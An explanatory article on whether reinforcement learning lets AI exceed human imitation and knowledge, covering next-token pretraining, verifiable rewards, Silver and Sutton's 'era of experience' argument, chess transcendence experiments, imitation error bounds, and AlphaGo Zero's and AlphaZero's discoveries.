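# Whether reinforcement learning at scale takes AI beyond imitating people and beyond human knowledge

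## Background: learning from examples and learning from reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from two kinds of training. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. We might expect a system that learns from examples to end up about as good as those examples. RL has no such obvious limit, because it can reward an answer that no person has written. Researchers disagree about whether RL takes language models past that limit in practice, even with a great deal of computing power. Some of the disagreement arises because people use the word "beyond" to mean at least three different things.

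### Predicting the next word

Pretraining starts with a very large body of text, including web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the tokens so far and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *RLP* (2025) traces next-token prediction to Claude Shannon's work of 1951 and attributes its continued dominance to its good results across many tasks and its match with the way these models write, from left to right.

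In symbols, as *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) sets them out, the training maximizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

where $x_0, \ldots, x_T$ are the tokens of a text and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The logarithm is zero when the network gave the true next token a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a confident wrong guess costs a great deal.

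For example, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models after pretraining, asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and they add up to 77. Suppose a web page in the training text adds them one at a time. After "41 + 17 =", the next token on the page is "58". If the network gives "58" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.1). If training raises the probability to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.1. Training adjusts the network in the same way for every other token on the page, including the commas.

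The formula does not measure whether the text is true. If a pupil on another page counts 1 as a prime and arrives at 78, the training pushes the network towards predicting 78 there. The network learns what people tend to write in a given context, including their mistakes. But it cannot store every sum on the web, and being able to add helps it predict sums it has not seen. It therefore learns some arithmetic, along with grammar and a great many facts, without anyone setting out to teach them. In *Claude's constitution*, which describes how its models should behave, Anthropic also expects Claude to reason in human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training.

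The product of pretraining is a base model, and it continues text instead of answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", Lambert notes, a base model might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would. Given the problem about primes, it might write a solution, or it might write the next item of the homework. Developers usually deal with this by supervised fine-tuning: they show the model questions paired with good answers and train it to predict the answers, using the same formula as before. (In research on RL, "base model" often means the model as it stood just before the RL began, whether or not it had gone through this step.)

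Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation learning, because they train a model to reproduce what a demonstrator did in the same situation. The demonstrator can be a person or another model, as in distillation, where developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Learning from a score

RL is older than language models. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI has to move from human data to data from its own activity, and describes RL as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off. It gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it flips the switch at random and the temperature swings. Over many rounds it repeats the actions that led to reward more often, until it has learned to heat the room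 when it is cold and stop when it is warm, without ever being shown a correct sequence of actions.

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For the thermostat, it could be a table with a few entries. For a language model, it is the network itself, and the actions are the tokens it writes. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the question to the end of the answer. The thermostat can start with random behaviour because it has only two possible actions. A language model with random parameters would write noise, which would earn no reward under any scoring system, so RL on language models starts with a network that can already write plausible solutions.

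The problem about primes now serves as a task instead of a text. The training software gives the model the question and samples, say, eight rollouts, which differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Perhaps three of them end in 77. Two count 1 as a prime and get 78, one leaves out 2 and gets 75, one includes 9 and gets 86, and one never reaches an answer. A verifier then decides which attempts succeeded. Here it can be a few lines of code that extract the final number and compare it with 77, giving a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A formula then turns the eight scores into small changes to the parameters, so that the model becomes more likely to write what the three successful rollouts contained. The cycle repeats with other problems and eventually with this one again. Lambert remarks that supervised fine-tuning usually passes over its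 data once or twice, while this kind of training may return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* writes the goal as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\; o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(o,a)\,]$$

which is the average reward $r$ over questions $q$ with reference answers $a$, drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, and over outputs $o$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes in response. Compared with the pretraining formula, the important change is in where the text comes from. In pretraining, people wrote the tokens $x_0, \ldots, x_T$. In RL, the model wrote $o$.

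This leaves the model freer to vary its method than imitation does. Imitating the web page meant reproducing every step of the sum, including the order of the additions, whereas the verifier checks only the final number. A rollout could add 3 + 17 and 7 + 13 to make 20 each, add 11 + 19 to make 30, and then add the remaining 2 and 5. Even if nobody had ever written the solution that way, it would earn the same reward as adding the primes one at a time. If this method also led to fewer mistakes, it would be rewarded more often and become more common. The verifier also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A rollout that counts 1 as a prime and then gets a total that is one too low also ends at 77 and earns the full reward.

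RL has a limit too. If all eight rollouts fail, they all score 0, and comparing them provides no signal for updating the model. The same is true if all eight succeed. RL changes a model only through attempts that the model itself produced, and much of the later argument depends on how much this restricts RL.

The meaning of "verifier" has changed somewhat. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used the word for a second neural network trained to judge solutions to grade-school math problems. The solving model wrote many candidate solutions, and the verifier picked the one it ranked highest. The term now covers anything that decides whether an attempt succeeded, from the rules of a game to a program that checks formal proofs line by line. For code, it is often a set of tests. In Lambert's example, the verifier runs a function that should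 return Fibonacci numbers and checks whether the tenth is 55.

When an automatic check supplies the score, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from Tülu 3, an open project from autumn 2024 that Lambert worked on. The team first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards. Lambert explains that a ground truth is an answer somebody already has, like the 77, whereas a test suite or proof checker can approve a solution to a problem nobody has solved, as long as the problem can be stated precisely enough to check.

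An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes its scores from people's preferences between answers, usually through a network trained to predict them. It suits tasks where no program can mark the answer, such as explaining an idea from economics clearly. A statistical study with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains that the main difficulty with human preferences is that the judgements are noisy and people differ. Automatic checks give cleaner scores, but successes may be rare, and the difficulty is finding any. RLVR still spread quickly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a year-end review that Willison (2025) quotes, described it as the major new stage that developers added to their training in 2025.

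### Three meanings of "beyond"

A claim that RL takes a model "beyond" something needs a point of comparison, and three are common. Superhuman performance means doing a task better than the best people. New ability means solving what the base model could not solve. New knowledge means producing something that nobody had. A system can meet one of these standards without meeting all three, but people easily confuse them, partly because a striking case, such as a program that proves a famous conjecture, may satisfy them all.

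A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplying long numbers, but it contributes nothing to mathematics. The product of two random twelve-digit numbers has very likely never been written down, yet anyone with paper and patience could get it by a method taught in school. Novelty alone is too weak a test, so new knowledge, in the sense that matters here, is a result that people lacked and had no routine way of getting. The boundary is not sharp, since a great deal of honest science is routine work that nobody had done yet, but long multiplication clearly doesn't qualify.

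New ability is the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on what a model could not do before. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every string of tokens, so it could write almost any solution by luck. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a practical test based on what a model can produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and further training. They call this set of behaviours the model's accessible support. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviour inside the set more reliable, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

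A model can seem unable to solve a problem because it was given too small a budget of attempts. If a base model solves a problem in one rollout out of a thousand, someone who tries it once will almost certainly conclude that it cannot solve the problem, while someone who tries it a thousand times has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one success. Careful comparisons therefore state how many attempts each model had. If the chance per rollout is one in 10<sup>50</sup>, no practical budget would help, and it is fair to say that the model "could not" solve the problem.

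A small model can gain abilities from a larger one and still be far less capable than the best people. For *TinyGSM* (2023), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write a large collection of grade-school word problems with solutions in Python code, then trained a much smaller model on them. This kind of training can let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. The gain comes from imitation, and it involves neither superhuman performance nor new knowledge, since a capable pupil and the larger model could already solve the problems. Li and Liu warn against treating learning from examples as mere copying and learning from reward as discovery, because a model can learn something new from good enough examples, and a reward may only make an old habit more frequent.

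Superhuman performance does not require new ability either. In a contest that allows one answer per question, a model that finds the right answer in one rollout out of 50 would come last. If training raises that to 49 out of 50, the same model may beat every human entrant, even though anyone could have found the same answers by sampling the base model a few hundred times per question and checking the results.

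A system can also produce new knowledge without superhuman skill or RL. A graduate student who proves a minor lemma has added to what humanity knows without being the best mathematician in the department. A base model might do the same if someone sampled it often enough and ran the output through a proof checker, since it has been trained on more text than any person could read and may combine two results that no reader had connected. A result that is new to the world may therefore already be within the base model's reach. Silver and Sutton are referring to new knowledge when they write that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. This is true of the finished theorem, but the steps towards it may or may not lie outside that data.

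The three claims therefore need different evidence. A match against experts can establish superhuman performance. To find out whether training added a new ability, researchers have to check whether the base model can already do the task when given many attempts. Only people who know the literature can judge whether a result is new to human knowledge.

For language models, the debate has mainly been about whether RL can create new abilities, followed closely by whether it can create new knowledge. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question unresolved, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) was still disputing it in November. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents the two main answers. One is that the base model could already write the right solutions after pretraining, and RL only makes them more frequent.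 The other is that RL can create abilities and knowledge that were absent from the data, because a model that builds on its own successes can reach solutions that the base model never would have.

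## The argument that imitation stops at human level

The belief that RL can add what the data lack often rests on the claim that a system which learns by imitating people cannot become better than them. David Silver and Richard Sutton made an influential version of this claim in 2025. Silver was a key developer of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning.

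They argue, roughly, that human data are running out, at least the kind that would still improve a strong system, and that a system that learns only from human data can at best match the people who produced them. A system that acts and observes the results makes its own data, and those data improve as the system does. They conclude that superhuman ability has to come from experience.

### The case for experience

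Silver and Sutton's argument about data scarcity mainly concerns mathematics, coding and science. They write that developers have already used most of the high-quality sources, or soon will, and that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement of the slowdown.

Silver and Sutton are more cautious about a ceiling on imitation than people who repeat the argument tend to be. They write that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. They do state a ceiling without qualification for a different method, reinforcement learning from human judgement. Suppose a model proposes a cake recipe and an expert scores it by reading it. If the expert wrongly expects the cake to taste bad, the recipe gets a low score and the model learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton would instead have someone bake the cake,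 eat it and report how it tasted. They call this a grounded reward, because it measures a consequence of the action.

A model trained on human ratings cannot learn a strategy its raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton conclude that such training keeps agents within existing human knowledge, but that doesn't follow. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found, such as a shorter proof of a theorem they already know. The model is therefore limited by what its raters can recognise, which is often more than they can do themselves.

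Silver and Sutton argue more persuasively from history. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, which a system that only absorbs what people currently think cannot do.

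They also argue that data from experience improves as the learner does. A system eventually learns all it can from any fixed method of producing training data. But when a system learning from experience masters one class of problems, it starts to succeed occasionally at the next, and those successes become new data. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes formal proofs. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The checker matters as much as the volume, because without it AlphaProof would have had no way to tell which of its attempts were proofs.

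### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton later made a broader criticism in *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel's interview of September 2025. He says that language models learn from situations paired with what a person did, and that nothing in those pairs makes one response right and another wrong. In his view, a system without a goal has no standard for a good action. It also has no ground truth, so he argues that what it absorbs from text cannot count as prior knowledge, which is an initial belief that the learner can later check. He adds that when a conversation takes an unexpected turn, the model does not adjust itself as an animal would.

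Patel objected that predicting trillions of tokens of internet text requires a model of the world. Sutton answered that people have the world model and the network mimics them, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel also pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted mathematics as an exception, because working out the consequences of assumptions is a matter of computation and a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said a system has to learn about the physical world by observing it.

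In July 2026 Sutton repeated the case at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. 金 (2026) reports the speech in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Sutton granted that current systems are very useful, but said they lack rewards to judge their own behaviour by, have trouble verifying facts, and cannot produce new knowledge by this method.

This is a largely accurate description of pretraining, but it fits less well once developers add RLVR, which supplies both a goal and a check. Patel argued that imitation gives a model sensible first attempts, some of which succeed, and that experience can build on those. Sutton replied mostly by talking about researchers. He said they could start from human knowledge, but that those who did so in the past became attached to it and lost to methods that relied on experience and computing power. He may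 well be right about the history, but it does not show that combining imitation with experience fails.

### How much human text is left

The claim about scarcity can be checked against *Will we run out of data?*, a June 2024 paper from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The group estimated the stock of public human text good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens, or some 240 trillion words, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. It gave an 80% chance that language models would be using the whole stock by a date between 2026 and 2032.

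When the text runs out depends partly on how developers spend their computing power. A smaller model costs less to run, so companies often train one on far more text than would be ideal for training cost alone. Epoch AI expected the text to run out by 2027 if developers used five times the ideal amount, and by 2025 if they used a hundred times. Its earlier forecast is also a reason for some caution. In 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, then moved the date to 2028 after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better than curated collections and that training on the same text several times can be useful.

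Training repeatedly on the same text helps only up to a point. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 result that a model can make up to four passes over the same text with almost no loss in quality, after which the gains shrink fast. The experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) allowed unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens. Further passes improved a model with 300 million parameters until it began to overfit, meaning that it fitted the training text more closely but predicted new text worse. Using a bigger model did not solve the problem either, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

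Whatever the exact date, the trend supports Silver and Sutton's argument. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that web data grow roughly linearly while the computing power for training grows exponentially. Developers can pay people to write more, and the blogger willdepue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that the leading companies are moving from much the same internet text to private collections made for training. But experts cannot increase their output exponentially. Human text is therefore becoming scarce relative to computing power, though nobody can say that it has run out.

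A shortage of text would not by itself limit models to human level. If a model could surpass people by learning from existing text, the shortage would only slow its progress after that. The argument therefore depends on the claim that an imitator can at best match its sources.

### What predicting many authors demands

Suppose a teacher writing an exercise multiplies the primes 43 and 47 and prints "the prime factors of 2,021 are 43 and 47". The teacher only had to multiply, but a network that predicts "43" from the words before it has to factor 2,021, which is harder, and the gap becomes enormous with longer primes. Or suppose a chemist measures the melting point of a new compound and records it. A network that predicts the number from the description of the compound has to anticipate the measurement. In passages like these, Sutton's distinction between predicting what a person would say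 and predicting what will happen mostly disappears.

Nothing in the pretraining formula limits a network to human ability. A network can keep lowering its penalty by predicting a page better than the page's author could, though training may not get it that far. For example, if a number is too hard for the network to factor, it will spread its probability over many possible answers and incur a higher penalty.

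Text also comes from many people, who make different mistakes. Take five judges who answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5\approx 0.68$$

If five judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. This gain depends entirely on independence. If the judges all make the same errors because they learned the subject from the same faulty book, the majority is right 60% of the time, however many of them vote. Even with independent judges, voting lowers accuracy if each is right only 40% of the time, since a majority of five is then right about 32% of the time.

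A language model's probabilities can work like a vote of this kind. Suppose that in some chess position half of all weak players find the right move, 30% make one blunder and 20% make another. A network that has learned to predict them perfectly gives the three moves those probabilities. If the software samples from them directly, the network blunders half the time, as the players do. But the software can change a setting called the temperature, usually written $\tau$. The standard method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. Near 0 the most likely move gets almost all the probability, so the network nearly always plays the right one.

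Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show that some step like this is necessary in the simplest case. Let $f_1, \ldots, f_k$ be $k$ experts who answer the same questions equally often, $\bar f$ the average of their answer probabilities, which is what a perfect imitator learns, and $R$ the average reward for following each. Then

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

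because an average cannot exceed its largest member. An imitator that samples at a temperature of 1 therefore never beats the best expert in this setting. At a low temperature it can, provided that the most popular answers earn more than the best single expert does.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training networks of 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, drawn from about a billion played in 2023. Each network's training games came only from players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The network learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, and was not given the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. To measure its strength, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. It lost a game if it failed to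 produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above any player whose games they were trained on. They lost this advantage at a temperature of 1. In games by the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that lowering the temperature removes many of these blunders.

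The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random slips. They found less variety of moves in common positions in the datasets with higher rating caps, which is consistent with this explanation.

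The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can at best match its best source. It is much weaker evidence against Silver and Sutton's cautious version, because a rating of 1500 is far below superhuman level, and the weakest Stockfish level in the test was rated about 1550. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

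In a follow-up, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other routes. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could know them already, and had simulated experts write about them. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and filled the rest with random errors, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. (A majority of judges who are right 20% of the time would fail on yes-or-no questions. Here the wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the truth was still the most common single answer.)

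Voting fails when non-experts share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. Lawyers comment on law more often than cryptographers do, so the text on legal questions leans towards lawyers' answers. In the simulation, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and the model came close to perfect accuracy when enough experts mostly kept to their own fields. This is probably the most familiar way chatbots exceed any individual, since nobody is a specialist in every subject.

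Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask where a book's author was born, when one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows the author's birthplace. A model with one billion parameters answered 34% correctly, while shortcuts based on which names appear together got 20%. When the model could write out the intermediate name first, it got more than 60%. A model trained by imitation can therefore give correct answers that none of its sources had, although the text already contained every fact it needed. Their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery, where the ability itself is missing from the data, which is the case Silver and Sutton care about most.

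### What imitation lacks

If every author in the training data believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, lowering the temperature only makes a model repeat the error more consistently, because there is no expert's answer for it to favour. The model might still assemble an argument against the belief from other things people wrote. Galileo, for instance, imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair weighs more than either stone and so should fall faster, which is a contradiction. But pretraining would penalise the model for predicting the correct conclusion on pages whose authors wrote the popular one. Dropping two stones settles the question regardless of what anyone wrote. Silver and Sutton's historical argument seems right to me here as a matter of logic, because an error that everyone shares needs a check from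 outside the shared opinion.

Imitators also have trouble recovering from their own mistakes. A demonstrator mostly shows what to do in situations that a competent performer gets into. Once the learner slips, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to slip again. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010):

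$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a task with $T$ steps, where each step costs at most 1, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the learner's. The learner's average chance of departing from the demonstrator, in the situations the demonstrator encounters, is $\varepsilon$. Roughly, the learner has $T$ chances to make a first slip, each with probability $\varepsilon$, and in the worst case a slip spoils all the remaining steps, up to $T$ of them. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, slips that affected only the step where they occurred would add 0.1 to the expected cost, whereas the bound allows an increase of 10. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

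This is a worst case, and the actual loss depends on how easily the learner can recover. Zhang and colleagues' chess networks had many examples to learn from, because weak players' games contain plenty of positions that follow a blunder. A model that learns mathematics from polished solutions sees few mistakes, so it has few examples of how to notice and correct one. RL helps because the rollouts contain the model's own mistakes, and attempts that recover from them earn the reward.

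In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed another remedy, which does not need reward. The learner acts, the demonstrator says what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and those answers are added to the training data. Under suitable conditions the loss then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. This is still imitation, and it needs a demonstrator who knows the right action, which a system trying to go beyond every demonstrator does not have.

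Silver and Sutton's conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form than they gave it. A model can outperform each of its sources by imitation alone when their errors differ, when they know different things, or when the answer follows from facts that they hold separately. It needs new experience, either its own or recorded by someone else, to correct an error that everyone shares or to learn a fact about the world that nobody has observed and that does not follow from what people already know. In mathematics, theorems already follow from the axioms in principle, so the case for experience is practical. Finding a proof takes many attempts, and a system that learns from checked attempts may search much better than one that only knows how people did it.

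## Self-play and search in board games

The board game Go provides the clearest case of an AI system that learned from attempts whose results were checked and went past human knowledge. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures stones by enclosing them completely. The game has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so no computer can work through them all.

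In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one at Go. Like a language model, AlphaGo began by imitating people. DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's networks to predict human experts' moves, then refined it by reinforcement learning.

In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move surprised Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls the move exceptionally strong and novel, and says people still discuss it as an example of superhuman knowledge. Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. But one brilliant move is weak evidence about how a program learned. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, provides much better evidence because DeepMind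 gave it no human games.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) describes a single neural network that starts with random parameters. From the current position and the last few before it, the network produces a list $p$ of probabilities for each of the 361 points on the board and the option to pass. It also produces a number $v$ that predicts the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

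Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores what might follow. It runs 1,600 simulations, which together take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move on the line. At each step of the line, the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

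$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $s$ is the position, $Q$ is the average value found after the move so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N$ counts how often simulations have tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network proposed but the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a position has only two legal moves, and the network gives 98% to an obvious one and 2% to an odd one. Suppose also that $c$ is 1 and the obvious move keeps leading to positions worth 0.1. After about 100 simulations, all on the obvious move, its score has fallen to about 0.2. The untried odd move now scores 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, so the search tries it. If the positions that follow turn out to be worth 0.5, all the remaining simulations go to the odd move, which ends with about 1,500 of the 1,600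 visits. These shares of the visits are the search's own probabilities, written $\pi$, so the odd move has risen from 2% to about 94%.

The program plays both sides of the game this way. (For the first 30 moves it picks moves at random according to $\pi$, so that the games vary, and after that it plays the most visited move.) At the end, the rules determine the winner. Each position in the game becomes a training example, paired with the search's probabilities and with the result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

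$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second term is the penalty from pretraining, with the search's probabilities in place of the token a person wrote. In the example, this term starts at about 3.7 and would fall to about 0.2 if the network learned to match the search. The last term, with a small constant $k$, discourages large parameters to prevent overfitting.

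AlphaGo Zero's network therefore learns to imitate a search that plays better than the network does alone. The search tests the network's proposed moves by looking at positions several moves later, where it is usually easier to tell who is ahead, and some of its lines reach the end of the game, where the rules give an exact score. Once the network has learned to propose the odd move immediately, the next search no longer has to run 100 simulations before trying it, and can look further ahead instead. A better network thus makes the same search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. If the network overrates some kind of position, it will keep losing from there, and training on the results of finished games will lower its forecast.

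A new network can still be worse than the old one, so after every 1,000 training steps DeepMind had the latest network play 400 games against the best one so far. The latest network took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of the 400.

### Better play, worse prediction of people

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. The larger network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

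Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. This network chose the same move as a human professional in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. But the self-taught program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. It was also better at judging positions, predicting the winners of professional games with smaller errors although it had never seen a human game. The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the limits of imitation, though, because amateurs played the KGS games.

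The programs' ratings help separate the effect of learning from that of search. A 200-point lead in rating means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Started from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | random play | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | random play | 3,055 |

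Without search, AlphaGo Zero's final network played slightly worse than AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015. Search during play added more than 2,000 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero's superhuman strength therefore depended on test-time compute as well as training, even though training had taught the network much of what earlier searches found.

In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say the program was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". AlphaGo Master casts doubt on this explanation. It began with human games, then used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and became far stronger than any person. The human start may be why Master ended up roughly 300 rating points weaker than AlphaGo Zero, but Master also relied on handcrafted features of the board, and the effects of the two can't be separated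 from the match results. The human start clearly did not hold Master at human level, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to take language models further by RL, since those models start from human text.

### New knowledge that reached people

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, long chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

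DeepMind then applied nearly the same method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and reached superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. Although the method was general, each trained network was specialized, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on RL and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

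AlphaZero's chess knowledge overlaps a good deal with ours. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts represented inside its network, though it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for the part that people lacked. They took positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, and compared the network's internal activity along the two lines. A concept, in their method, is a direction in that activity, written as a vector $v$ with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

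$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\;v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the activity along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the activity along the worse one. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Most such vectors are useless or describe familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because the network's activity on human games accounted for them about as well as its activity on AlphaZero's own games.

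In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the same square. Because of that small weakness, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade most players would reject, and still come out ahead.

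The grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the study can hardly support a stronger claim. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers checked for this kind of general improvement when they taught the earlier copies of AlphaZero, by training other copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no comparable group of grandmasters.

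There is much more evidence from Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It graded each move with KataGo, a publicly available superhuman program, by comparing the chance of winning after the human move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. The quality of professional play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

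After 2016, players also tended to play a new move earlier in the game, meaning the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game in the researchers' records. Before then, new moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones, measured by their effect on the chance of winning. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which closed most of the gap.

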